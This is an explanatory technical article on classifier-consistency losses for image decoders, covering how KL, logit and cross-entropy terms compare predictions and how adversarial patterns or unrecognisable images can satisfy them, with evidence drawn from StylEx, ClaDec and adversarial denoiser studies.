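# Classifier-consistency losses for image decoders, and how adversarial patterns satisfy them

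## What does a classifier-consistency term ask of a decoder?

A classifier-consistency term is a penalty used in training a decoder, a neural network that turns the internal numbers of another network, usually an image classifier, back into an image. The penalty grows as the classifier's prediction for the decoded image moves further from its prediction for the original. Researchers add it hoping that the decoded image will keep whatever the classifier relied on. But patterns that mean nothing to a human viewer can also make the predictions match, so a low penalty alone is not evidence that the decoded image kept anything from the original.

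### Classifiers, activations and decoders

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of an image and puts out a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" and "dog". In between lie its layers. Each layer computes a new set of numbers from the previous layer's numbers, using weights that the network acquired in training. The numbers that a layer produces for a given image are its activations. The last layer has just one number per class, the logit, which can take any value, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

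pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 2.2 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 5.2 and 3, about 0.90 and 0.10.

A decoder maps activations back to pixels. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained decoders on AlexNet, an eight-layer classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. With AlexNet's weights frozen, they trained a separate decoder for each layer to predict the image from that layer's activations. Images decoded from the earlier layers looked much like the originals, minus some fine detail. Even from the final 1,000 logits, the decoder recovered the colours and the rough position of large objects. When they trained AlexNet's weights together with the decoder's, the images from the upper layers were far better. They took the difference as an estimate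 of how much information AlexNet discards because it was not trained for reconstruction.

Recent work still pairs a frozen encoder with a trainable decoder. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes this arrangement for current image models. *Sphere Encoder 2* (Yue, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) uses it to generate new images, with the frozen network DINOv3 as the encoder.

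What the decoder learns depends on the loss, the number that training reduces. The standard choice is a reconstruction loss, typically mean squared error, which is the average of the squared pixel-by-pixel differences between the decoded image and the original.

### What pixel error leaves out

Many different images can produce nearly the same activations, but the decoder must produce a single output for all of them. Dosovitskiy and Brox showed that the output with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the natural images that could have produced those activations, which is blurred even when each of those images is sharp. Yue and colleagues attribute the blur in their own earlier generator partly to this averaging.

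Blur in a medical image can remove the one detail that matters while adding little to the mean squared error. Suppose a diagnosis rests on a lesion of 25 pixels, each 0.3 darker than the tissue around it, in a greyscale photograph of a retina that is 512 pixels on a side, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A decoder that paints over the lesion makes a squared error of 0.09 on 25 of the 262,144 pixels, so its mean squared error is about 0.0000086. A decoder that keeps the lesion but renders the whole photograph 0.01 too bright, which hardly anyone would notice, has a mean squared error of 0.0001, almost twelve times as large.

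Averaging makes the problem worse. Suppose the activations indicate that a lesion is present but leave ten positions for it equally likely. The decoder that minimizes squared error then draws ten smudges, each only 0.03 darker than its surroundings. The classifier may well classify that retina as healthy, even though the original activations indicated a lesion.

A reconstruction loss does not force the decoded image to receive the same label as the original, as Wu, Goodman and Ermon note in *Improving Compositionality of Neural Networks by Decoding Representations to Inputs* (2021). *Explaining in Style* (2021), which introduced the image generator StylEx for explaining classifiers, gives the example of retinal disease, whose signs a generator trained without the classifier may never draw.

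### The full objective

The consistency term puts that demand into the loss. Write x for the original image, x̂ for the decoded one, and f(x) and f(x̂) for the classifier's outputs on the two. The objective is then

L = R(x, x̂) + λ · C(f(x), f(x̂))

where R is the reconstruction loss, C the consistency term and λ a weight that the researcher chooses. Training lowers the average of L over many images by changing the decoder's weights and nothing else. The classifier stays frozen, but it is still part of the computation: to learn which way to adjust each pixel of x̂, the training procedure works backwards through the classifier's layers, and from the pixels it continues back into the decoder. This requires access to the classifier's weights. A service that only returns predictions is not enough.

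Schneider and Vlachos (2020), in *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, write the weight differently. They multiply the reconstruction loss by 1 − α and the classifier's loss by α, which amounts to λ = α / (1 − α). In the journal version, *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022), they describe α as a trade-off between comprehensibility (how much the pictures resemble what a person already knows) and fidelity to the classifier. The value of such a weight is hard to interpret without knowing how the losses are scaled. For example, Schneider and Vlachos sum the squared errors over all pixels instead of averaging them, which makes the reconstruction loss 1,024 times larger for a 32 by 32 greyscale image.

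### Ways of comparing two predictions

The most common way to compare two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For probabilities p and q over the same classes it is

KL(p, q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so the order matters. Suppose the classifier gives the original image (0.90, 0.10) and the decoded image (0.70, 0.30). Then

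KL(original, decoded) = 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.70) + 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.30) ≈ 0.116

KL(decoded, original) = 0.70 · ln(0.70/0.90) + 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.10) ≈ 0.154

The first version weights each class by its probability on the original image, so it most heavily penalizes a decoded image that loses a class the original supported. The second weights each class by its probability on the decoded image, so it most heavily penalizes support for a class the original had nearly ruled out. Here the second number is larger because the second class has risen from 0.10 to 0.30. If the decoded image instead makes the classifier overconfident, at (0.999, 0.001), the first number is larger, with KL(original, decoded) about 0.367 and KL(decoded, original) about 0.100. Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, train an autoencoder (an encoder and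 decoder together) with the first version, and StylEx uses the second. The two numbers are nearly equal when the predictions are already close, so the choice matters most early in training and on images that the decoder cannot match well.

The retinal example shows how much such a term can add to the loss. If the classifier gives the original photograph 0.90 for "diseased" and the painted-over one 0.10, the divergence is about 1.76 in either direction. The reconstruction loss for the same omission was 0.0000086. Even with λ at 0.001, the missing lesion adds about 200 times as much to the total loss through the classifier term as through the reconstruction term.

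A second option is to compare logits instead of probabilities. Softmax flattens differences near certainty, so probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 are almost the same even though their logits differ clearly. A distance between logits retains that difference. It can also penalise differences that don't affect the prediction, as with the logits (2.2, 0) and (5.2, 3) above, unless the researcher first subtracts the mean from each set. Yue and colleagues match logits through a centred cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two sets and ignores their overall size. They take the logits from a ConvNeXt network, not from the DINOv3 encoder whose activations they decode. The formula for C allows the classifier and the encoder to be different networks, but agreement then gives some information about the classifier and little about the encoder.

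The third family uses cross-entropy with a single label, which is −ln q, where q is the probability that the classifier gives that label on the decoded image. The label can be the classifier's top class for the original, which preserves its decision but discards its uncertainty. A decoded image with exactly the original's probabilities of (0.90, 0.10) still has a loss of 0.105, and the loss approaches zero only as the classifier approaches full certainty. An intermediate variant from Vacanti and Van Looveren raises the original's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one. With T at 0.5, (0.90, 0.10) becomes roughly (0.99, 0.01), which the decoder then has to match.

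The label can also be the true class, as assigned by a human annotator, which is what Schneider and Vlachos use in ClaDec, their classifier-decoder. The following table gives the loss for two decoded images under each variant. The classifier's prediction for the original image is (0.90, 0.10) throughout.

| Consistency term | Decoded: (0.70, 0.30) | Decoded: (0.90, 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| KL(original, decoded) | 0.116 | 0 |
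| KL(decoded, original) | 0.154 | 0 |
| Squared distance between logits, mean subtracted | 0.911 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy, predicted label (first class) | 0.357 | 0.105 |
| Cross-entropy, true label, classifier was right (first class) | 0.357 | 0.105 |
| Cross-entropy, true label, classifier was wrong (second class) | 1.204 | 2.303 |

The last row, cross-entropy with the true label, behaves unlike the others. Suppose the photograph shows a cat, but the classifier gives "dog" 0.90 and "cat" 0.10. Every term that compares the classifier's two predictions is lower when the classifier also predicts "dog" for the decoded image. This preserves the error, so a person may be able to see in the decoded image what was dog-like about the cat. With cross-entropy against the true label, a perfect copy of the photograph has a loss of 2.303, a copy that moves the classifier towards "cat" has a lower loss,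 and an image that the classifier gets right has the lowest. Strictly speaking, this is no longer a consistency term, since it does not use the original prediction.

The choice between the true and the predicted label matters more when the classifier errs more often. In the journal version of their paper, Schneider and Vlachos report test accuracies above 99% for their classifiers on handwritten digits, so the two labels are nearly always the same. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, they report only "above 45%", so the labels may disagree on as many as half of the test images. The true label is the wrong target there for anyone who wants to understand the classifier's mistakes. Using the true label also requires annotated images, which the other variants do not need.

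Feature matching, a related penalty, is also meant to preserve the classifier's errors. It compares the two images' activations at an inner layer. *Perception Visualization* (Giulivi, Carman and Boracchi, 2022) uses it because a decoder trained only on image differences may learn to restore the input whether or not the classifier recognized it.

### Agreement without content

All these terms assume that if the classifier responds to two images in the same way, the images share the content that produced the response. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets them wrong, are a long-standing reason to doubt this. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the classic example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, using GoogLeNet, another classifier of photographs. They computed whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would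 increase the classifier's error, then moved every pixel in that direction by the same amount, which corresponded to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store. The two pictures look the same to a human, but GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3%.

Newer models are still vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes attacks on systems that combine a language model with an image encoder, where a small perturbation of the image changes the text the system writes about it.

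*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) defines adversarial examples by the mistake they are designed to cause, and stresses that they need not be invisible, though they often are. The term "adversarial example" fits decoders awkwardly because decoder training involves no attacker, and the pattern makes the classifier's output match the original prediction rather than causing a mistake. "Adversarial pattern" is the better name here for a change to an image that strongly moves the classifier's output but shows a person no corresponding content.

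A decoder that lowers its consistency term with an adversarial pattern has reached a degenerate solution, one that makes the loss small without achieving what the loss's designer intended. Degenerate solutions can take two quite different forms.

A classifier can label a decoded image correctly even when the image is unrecognisable. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced something close to this in *Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations*. To protect privacy, they wanted images that one designated classifier could use and others could not. They trained an encoder and decoder on the frozen classifier's cross-entropy with the true label, plus a penalty that compresses the code between the two, with no pixel loss. On CIFAR-100, the designated classifier reached up to 72.23% accuracy on the resulting images, while every other classifier they tried fell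 below 2%, where guessing would give 1%. A filter that removes parts of the code irrelevant to the designated classifier contributed to this gap, and the accuracies are for networks, not human viewers. Even so, the images probably contain little ordinary visible evidence of their class, since other classifiers built for the same 100 classes did little better than chance.

In the other, the decoded image looks plausible, often very like the original, and carries a pattern too faint to see. A reconstruction loss gives little protection against this, though it readily exposes an unrecognisable image, whose pixels are far from the original's. On the 0-to-1 scale of the retinal example, moving every pixel up or down by one step of an 8-bit image adds about 0.000015 to the mean squared error, less than a sixth of what the unnoticeable brightening added. For the cat that the classifier mistook for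 a dog, a decoder could return the same cat, slightly blurred, with a pattern over it that restores the 0.90 for "dog". The reconstruction loss and the consistency term would both be low, but a person searching the picture for whatever had looked like a dog would find only a cat.

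## What happened when decoders were trained with such a term?

The effect of a consistency term on the decoded images depended largely on the other losses used in training. StylEx, a generator with several other losses, made changes that people could see and name, while decoders with no other loss produced unrecognisable images. These systems also differ in data, classifier and purpose, so they can only be compared loosely. One of them, ClaDec, allows a more direct comparison because it was trained with different weights on the reconstruction loss.

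### StylEx and GLANCE

StylEx makes counterfactual images, which are edited to show what would change the classifier's prediction. For a classifier of cats and dogs, an edit might enlarge the pupils and so lower the probability of "cat". *Explaining in Style* rejects adversarial examples as explanations because people usually cannot interpret the change that flips the prediction.

StylEx trains an encoder together with its generator. The encoder compresses each image into a vector, and StylEx appends the classifier's output for that image. The generator works from this combined vector, not from the classifier's inner layers. It is a StyleGAN2-type network that converts the vector into a list of numbers called style coordinates and draws the image from those.

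Several losses besides the consistency term restrict what the decoder can produce. An adversarial loss (unrelated to adversarial examples) penalizes images that a second network, the discriminator, can distinguish from real photographs. A reconstruction loss compares the pixels of the original and generated images, and a perceptual loss compares the activations they produce in another trained network. Another loss compares the encoder's vectors for the two images.

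After training, a search procedure changes one style coordinate at a time and keeps those that move the classifier's output most. The main test counts how many of 1,000 images change class when the procedure alters up to ten of these coordinates. The StylEx team ran the same search on a generator trained without the classifier.

| Classifier | Images flipped, generator trained without the classifier | Images flipped, full StylEx |
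|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

Training with the classifier made almost no difference for faces, presumably because any good face generator has to represent age and gender anyway. It made a large difference for leaves and retinas, where the classes differ in small local details. Without the classifier, the generated retinal images all fell into the "healthy" class. As in the lesion example above, the signs of disease were missing, and no setting of the generator's coordinates could produce them.

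It is unknown how much of the gain comes from the consistency term, because the generator without the classifier lacks both that term and the appended classifier output. The appended output could help by itself, since a generator that receives "diseased" as part of its input can lower its reconstruction loss by drawing the lesions that usually go with that label, even if no loss compares predictions.

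Another problem is that the classifier used in training also decides whether an image has flipped, so a style coordinate that added an adversarial pattern would count as a flip too. The 100% for retinas therefore shows that the generator can change this classifier's prediction, but not that it does so through visible signs of disease.

A two-part user study provides evidence about whether people can see the changes. In the first part, participants watched two animations of one attribute changing, then picked which of two others showed the same attribute, a task where guessing would give 50%. For perceived gender, they were right 96% of the time with StylEx's attributes and 78% with attributes from an earlier method, which picks coordinates in a standard StyleGAN2. The corresponding figures were 98% and 85% for perceived age, 93% and 65% for cats and dogs, and 92% and 91% for leaves. In the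 second part, other participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. For all but one of StylEx's attributes, all the descriptions shared a word. For the age classifier's top attribute, that word was "glasses".

The attributes of these classifiers are therefore visible and consistent. But the user study included no retinal images, where the classifier's involvement mattered most. For those, the evidence is the team's own observation that the top attributes match known indicators of the disease. The study also compared StylEx with a different method of choosing attributes, so it cannot show how the consistency term affected visibility. A coordinate that draws glasses could also add a faint pattern. The participants' descriptions show that the glasses are there, and the flip test shows that the coordinate changes the classifier's output, but neither shows that the glasses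 cause the change.

In *GLANCE*, Kori, Glocker and Toni (2022) used a similar generator but fed it the classifier's own activations from just before the last layer, with a little random noise added. Their loss combines the StyleGAN2 losses with a reconstruction loss, a cross-entropy consistency term and a penalty that ties some of the generator's internal numbers to known attributes, such as the thickness of a handwritten stroke. They write that the reconstructed images contain only features that matter to the classifier's decision. Their training does not guarantee this, because the decoder can lower the reconstruction loss by reproducing any detail it can infer from the activations, whether or not the classifier uses it. Their main results are for all the losses together, so the consistency term's contribution is again unknown.

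### ClaDec's weight sweep

ClaDec trains its decoder only on the reconstruction loss, with weight 1 − α, and the cross-entropy with the true label, with weight α. Setting α to zero gives the basic version, an ordinary decoder. ClaDec uses no discriminator or perceptual loss.

Schneider and Vlachos also trained a reference autoencoder to separate the classifier's effects from general weaknesses of decoders, such as blur. It has the same architecture, but its encoder is trained for reconstruction instead of classification. A viewer compares the original image with the reference reconstruction and the decoded image. Anything missing from both reconstructions may be due to the decoder, while a difference between them points to the classifier. For handbags from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, both reconstructions lost the fine texture, but only the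 reference kept the exact grey tones. They conclude that the classifier does not rely on grey tones.

The basic version could already show some of the classifier's mistakes. In one misclassified picture of a sandal, the gaps between the straps had disappeared by the third layer from the end, and the decoded image resembled a sneaker, while the reference reconstruction still looked like a sandal. The decoder could show this without a consistency term because the activations had lost or altered the relevant detail.

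Schneider and Vlachos then varied α for decoders of the last convolutional layer, which is the second-to-last layer overall. In the journal version, they report the following reconstruction losses on Fashion-MNIST for two common types of classifier, VGG and ResNet. Each loss is an average over five training runs.

| α | Reconstruction loss, VGG | Reconstruction loss, ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (classification loss only) | 285.5 | 416.5 |
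| 0.999 | 25.4 | 34.5 |
| 0.99 | not reported | 19.0 |
| 0.9 | 8.35 | 13.3 |
| 0 (reconstruction loss only) | 7.49 | 12.2 |

The conference paper prints the VGG figures with the α column reversed, so 285.5 appears beside α = 0. This must be a labelling error, because under the paper's equation the decoder ignores the classifier completely at α = 0, and according to the text, α = 1 is the setting that gives uninterpretable images. The journal version prints the same figures with the column corrected.

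With the classification loss alone, the classifier's loss on the decoded images fell to 0.0 and the images became unrecognisable to people. The reconstruction loss is a sum over 1,024 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a blank mid-grey picture differs from the original by at most 0.5 at each pixel, so its loss is at most 1,024 × 0.5² = 256. On that scale, the decoded images were further from the originals than a blank grey picture would have been. They still carried information about the class, since new classifiers trained on them reached about 90% accuracy.

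Even a modest weight on the reconstruction loss brought recognisable shapes back, which is encouraging for practical use but does not show that those shapes lowered the classification loss. The last two rows of the table compare training without and with the classification loss. Without it, the VGG classifier's cross-entropy on the decoded images averaged 4.4. Spreading probability evenly over the ten classes would give 2.30, so the classifier was confidently wrong on some of these images, even though people could recognise them well. With the classification loss, at α = 0.9, the published cross-entropy dropped to 0.75, and the true value is probably much lower because the total loss in the same row leaves room for only about 0.01. The reconstruction loss rose by just 11%.

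A small change in pixels therefore removed most of the classifier's errors. The decoder may have sharpened an outline that the classifier needed or added a faint adversarial pattern, and either would produce these numbers.

As α increased, the handles of the decoded handbags became more alike, which Schneider and Vlachos take as a sign that the network has learned a prototypical handbag. Because this change is visible, it counts against the idea that the decoder relied on faint patterns alone. However, the use of the true label complicates their conclusion. A loss that rewards any evidence for "handbag", whatever the particular picture shows, pushes every handbag towards the same target, even if the original activations accurately recorded the difference between two handles.

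The reference autoencoder does not help decide between these possibilities, because it learns only from the reconstruction loss. When α is above zero, a difference between the two reconstructions can come from the classifier's activations or from the additional loss. A second reference autoencoder with an ordinary encoder and the same classification loss would distinguish these two causes.

### Denoisers that keep a pixel loss

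More detailed measurements come from research on defences against adversarial attacks. One such defence is a denoiser, a network trained to return the clean original from an attacked image before it goes to the classifier. Its input is an image instead of activations, but its loss can have the same form as a decoder's. Researchers know exactly what the attack added to each pixel, so they can compare it with what the denoiser removed.

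Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, found that when they trained a denoiser on absolute pixel error alone, the classifier gave the denoised image the same label as the clean original in only 42.8% of cases. They therefore added a consistency term with two parts. The first compares the classifier's predictions on the denoised and clean images. The second adds whatever the denoiser removed to the clean image and requires the result to fool the classifier in the same way as the attacked image did. This second part serves their aim of recovering the perturbation and learning what the attacker intended, as well as cleaning the image.

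*Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues, 2021) describes REDRL, a system with a similar aim. REDRL reconstructs the clean image, subtracts it from the attacked one and uses the remainder to recognise which algorithm made the attack. The pixel loss has a weight of 0.01, the feature-matching loss 0.1 and the consistency term 1.0. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, using the remainder raised recognition accuracy from 59.4% to 85.5%.

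For one algorithm, DeepFool, the estimated perturbation worked better than the true one (75.3% against 64.0%). An estimate made only by removing the attack should not contain more information about the attack than the attack itself. But the recognition loss also trains the reconstructing network, so it may have learned to leave marks in the estimate that make the attack easier to identify. If so, the network used the image to pass information to another network despite having a pixel loss. However, that pixel loss was weak, and the recognition loss is different from the consistency term.

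*Reconstructive Training for Real-World Robustness in Image Classification*, by Patrick, Geyer and colleagues, describes a clearer case. Their autoencoder's loss combined a pixel loss with the cross-entropy between a frozen VGG19 classifier's predictions and the true labels. VGG19 correctly classified 72.2% of the unaltered photographs, but only 6.0% after the one-step attack behind the panda example. After an autoencoder trained on such attacks processed the attacked photographs, accuracy was 75.2%, higher than on the originals.

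Patrick and colleagues' explanation is that the attack leaks the true label. An attacker computes the perturbation from that label, so the pattern contains information about it, which the autoencoder had learned to use. They call this a form of overfitting and describe what the autoencoder adds to the image as "counter-noise". Unaltered photographs contain no such information, and on those the autoencoder lowered the accuracy to 66.5%.

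They also tested the autoencoder with Inception v3, a classifier not used in training. Attacks against Inception v3 reduced its accuracy from 70.5% to 13.2%, and the autoencoder raised it to 46.6%. Patrick and colleagues take this partial recovery as evidence that the autoencoder moves images back towards the original data and does not merely exploit VGG19. They also note that adversarial perturbations often work on several networks, so a counter-perturbation might too. The drop from 75.2% to 46.6% suggests that part of the benefit was specific to VGG19, although the attacked images differed between the two tests.

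### A denoiser guided only by logits

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) dropped the pixel loss in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. Their denoiser estimates the adversarial noise and subtracts it from the attacked image. This keeps the output close to the input at the start of training, but the loss doesn't require it to stay close. In the main version, the loss is the absolute difference between the classifier's logits on the denoised image and on the clean image. They also tried versions that used feature matching, the true label and, for comparison, pixel error.

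The following accuracies are for Inception v3 on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. The weak attacks change each pixel by at most 4 of the 255 brightness steps, and the strong attacks by at most 16.

| Loss used to train the denoiser | Clean images | Weak attacks | Strong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Pixel error | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% |
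| Inner-layer activations | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% |
| Logits | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% |
| True label | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% |

The pixel-trained denoiser removed more than 60% of the pixel error that the strong attacks had caused, but the classifier did no better. Liao and colleagues traced the images through the classifier and found that the small remaining error grew from layer to layer, and by the top layer was nearly as large as the attacked image's error. Training on logits prevented this. In the last row, where the loss included the true label, the classifier did slightly better on weakly attacked images than on clean ones, which is a milder form of the effect that Patrick and colleagues observed.

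The logit-trained denoiser achieved its high accuracy even though its outputs were further from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the attacked images had been. To find out why, Liao and colleagues plotted, for each pixel, the amount the denoiser subtracted against the amount the attack had added, and fitted a straight line. Perfect denoising would put every point on a line with slope 1. The pixel-trained denoiser had a slope below 1, so on average it removed only part of the attack. The logit-trained denoiser had a slope above 1, so on average it removed more than the attack had added.

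If an attack raises a pixel's brightness from 100 to 110, a denoiser with a slope of 0.8 subtracts 8 and leaves 102. A denoiser with a slope of 1.2 subtracts 12 and leaves 98, below the original value. If the attack's change hurts the classifier, this overshoot shifts the pixel in the direction that helps it.

Overshoot alone cannot account for the extra noise. In this example it leaves an error of 2 where the attack had caused an error of 10, and it would leave more error than the attack only if the slope were above 2. The rest comes from the large scatter around the line, which means the denoiser also made many changes that were not proportional to what the attack had done at the same pixel.

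Liao and colleagues conclude that their network removes some of the adversarial noise and also adds a perturbation that favours the correct prediction. They call it an "anti-adversarial transformer" because it makes the attacked image easy to classify without restoring the original. This is the most direct evidence that training through a frozen classifier can teach a network to write helpful patterns into an image that otherwise looks normal. However, the layer-by-layer measurements average over only 30 images, and the accuracies do not separate the two mechanisms' contributions to the recovery.

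Either the added patterns worked for more than one network, or they mattered less than the noise removal. When Liao and colleagues used the denoiser trained with Inception v3 to protect a ResNet, accuracy under the strong attacks was 71.7%, compared with 72.9% for a denoiser trained with that ResNet and 38.4% without a denoiser.

A version of the system that matched inner-layer activations won the defence competition at the 2017 NIPS conference, ahead of 106 other teams. But Liao and colleagues had computed their attacks against the classifier alone, as if the attacker did not know about the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran a standard attack on the denoiser and classifier as one network. With changes of at most 4 brightness steps per pixel, they reduced the accuracy to 0% and could always make the system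 output the label they chose.

This later failure matters less for decoders than the noise measurements do, because someone who uses a decoder to explain a classifier is rarely under attack. But it rules out interpreting the earlier accuracies as evidence that matching logits had taught the denoiser to restore the image content on which the prediction should depend. The denoiser worked on perturbations similar to those in its training set, but others just as small could defeat it.

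### Matching predictions and nothing else

The autoencoder of Vacanti and Van Looveren was even less constrained. Its basic version was trained on the KL divergence alone, with no pixel loss, and had no direct path from input to output. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the encoder reduced each image from 3,072 numbers to 40, and the decoder built a new image from those. Unlike the denoisers, the autoencoder was trained without attacked images.

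Vacanti and Van Looveren tested their autoencoder on the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. The attack reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-56 classifier from 93.2% to zero. When they passed the attacked images through the autoencoder first, accuracy was 80.5%. With an autoencoder of the same design trained on mean squared pixel error, it was 16.5%.

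The images behind the 80.5% did not show the objects in question. Vacanti and Van Looveren say that a decoded image "looks like noise at first glance", although the classifier assigns it to the right class. They print a few examples but did not ask viewers to identify them, so it is unknown how often a person could make out the object.

They regard this as a strength. An attacker tailors a perturbation to one image and to the classifier's behaviour near it. If the autoencoder moves the image to a distant region, where the classifier behaves differently, the perturbation should stop working. A pixel loss would keep the decoded image near the attacked one and might preserve the perturbation. This argument is reasonable for a defence, because only the classifier receives the decoded image. The same behaviour defeats the purpose of an explanation, since a person who sees noise learns nothing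 about why the classifier made its prediction.

The gap between 80.5% and 16.5% may have less to do with adversarial perturbations than it appears to. The pixel-trained autoencoder scored between 16.1% and 16.6% under every attack in the comparison, including one at three very different strengths. If surviving perturbations were the main problem, stronger attacks should have done more damage. It seems more likely that images rebuilt from 40 numbers were too blurred for ResNet-56 to classify, with or without an attack. A weaker classifier was more accurate on them, reaching 60.2% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, against 75.5% with the KL-trained autoencoder. On handwritten digits, which are easy to rebuild, the two losses gave almost the same result, 98.9% and 99.3%.

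If blur was indeed the obstacle, training on predictions led the decoder to compensate by adding whatever the classifier responds to. A decoder built for explanation is in the same situation, because it has to generate an image from incomplete information and still get the intended prediction from a classifier trained on sharp photographs.

Vacanti and Van Looveren also passed the unattacked test digits through the autoencoder, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 99.28% to 99.44%, a net gain of 16 digits out of 10,000. They count this as a success, which it is for a defence, but it is awkward if the decoded images are used to explain the classifier. The loss trained the autoencoder to preserve the classifier's original predictions, including its errors. On the corrected digits, the decoded images no longer contained what had caused the error, which is what a person studying the classifier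 would want to see.

As with the logit-guided denoiser, attackers who knew both networks could reduce accuracy to nearly zero. But these attacks were fragile. When Vacanti and Van Looveren replaced the autoencoder with a copy from earlier in its training, accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack returned to 67.6%.

The privacy system of Guo and colleagues, whose decoder expands a code of 512 numbers into a full-size image, also belongs at this end of the range. They deliberately left out pixel and perceptual losses, because training a decoder to reproduce the original encourages it to keep fine details that other models could exploit. In both systems, the image moved away from the original, as the designers intended.

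### Evidence on decoders built for explanation

ClaDec, a decoder built for explanation, produced unrecognisable images when trained with the classification loss alone. The direct evidence for faint patterns in images that look right comes from denoisers. The published results for StylEx, GLANCE and ClaDec include no measurements of such patterns, so it is unknown whether these decoders produced them.

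Denoisers may be more prone to this than decoders built for explanation. Liao and colleagues trained their denoiser on 210,000 attacked images, so it could learn what adversarial perturbations look like and how to reverse them. It also passed the input image directly to the output and only had to compute a correction, which makes fine pixel-level changes easy. A decoder for explanation doesn't have those examples or that direct path, and must generate the whole image from activations.

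The autoencoder of Vacanti and Van Looveren weakens this argument, since it had neither of them and still produced noise-like images that the classifier labelled correctly. But unlike a typical explanation decoder, it had no pixel loss. No direct test exists of the combination that matters most in practice, a decoder trained on ordinary images with a substantial reconstruction loss and a consistency term. The closest is ClaDec at α = 0.9, where pixel error rose slightly and the classifier's error dropped by a large amount, but the cause has not been established.

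Recent decoders have added little on this point. *Sphere Encoder 2* (2026) still uses a consistency term, the logit-matching loss, but to generate images rather than to explain a classifier. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) uses a decoder to study what a frozen image encoder represents, and trains it with a reconstruction loss such as mean squared error. This avoids the adversarial patterns but leaves the blur and omissions that the consistency term was meant to fix.

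*MEIcoder* (2025) describes a decoder that reconstructs what an animal was looking at from the recorded activity of its neurons. The developers tried a related kind of loss, perceptual losses based on pretrained networks. These compare embeddings, a network's internal description of an image, instead of its class predictions. Training became unstable, and the images acquired high-frequency artefacts, meaning fine-grained patterns that were not in the originals. The developers switched to a measure of structural similarity between the reconstruction and the original, combined with a discriminator.

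## Why can an adversarial pattern satisfy the term?

The activations that a decoder receives completely determine the classifier's prediction, but they usually don't determine the whole image. A decoder may therefore reconstruct everything that can be inferred from them and still produce an image that the classifier responds to differently than the original. Matching the original response requires a further change to the image, and the change that adds the least pixel error is typically an adversarial pattern. This argument is exact for a linear classifier but approximate for real networks, where it can fail if the decoder is too weak to produce the pattern, the consistency term has too little weight, or the classifier barely responds to such patterns.

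### Many images share one prediction

A classifier that sorts small colour images into ten classes takes 3,072 numbers as input and outputs ten probabilities. With 8 bits for each pixel value and 32 for each probability, there are 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ possible images and at most 2³²⁰ possible outputs, so on average at least 2²⁴²⁵⁶ images share each output. A consistency term has the same value for all images that share an output, so it does not distinguish the recognisable ones from the rest.

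We can't infer from this count what the images look like. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) describes how such images lie relative to each other. At any image, the confidence in a class rises fastest in one direction, the gradient. A small step at right angles to the gradient leaves the confidence almost unchanged, and a space of 3,072 dimensions has 3,071 independent directions at right angles to it. So wherever the gradient is not zero, the images with exactly the same confidence form a surface with just one dimension fewer than the space of all images. Matching all ten probabilities typically removes nine dimensions, since the probabilities sum to one, and leaves 3,063.

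Balasubramanian and colleagues used this to search for images that look different but get the same confidence from the classifier. They started from a photograph of a goose and moved in steps towards a photograph of a Scottish terrier. They removed the part of each step along the gradient and added a small correction whenever the confidence might drop. The final image looks like the terrier, but a ResNet-50 still labels it "goose" with very high confidence. The search also worked between photographs of other classes, and on a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks.

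A consistency term usually compares all the probabilities, which is a stricter demand. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) met it exactly. They used a classifier that can also run backwards, from its final numbers to an image. With 1,000 image classes, 1,000 of those numbers are the logits, and the others do not affect the prediction. The researchers combined the logits of one photograph with the other numbers of a second and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looks like the second photograph but receives exactly the 1,000 probabilities of the first. The classifier was about as accurate as a standard VGG19, and a gradient-based search found approximate matches for an ordinary ResNet-152 as well. The researchers attribute the effect partly to cross-entropy training, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence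 to name the class but not for using all of it.

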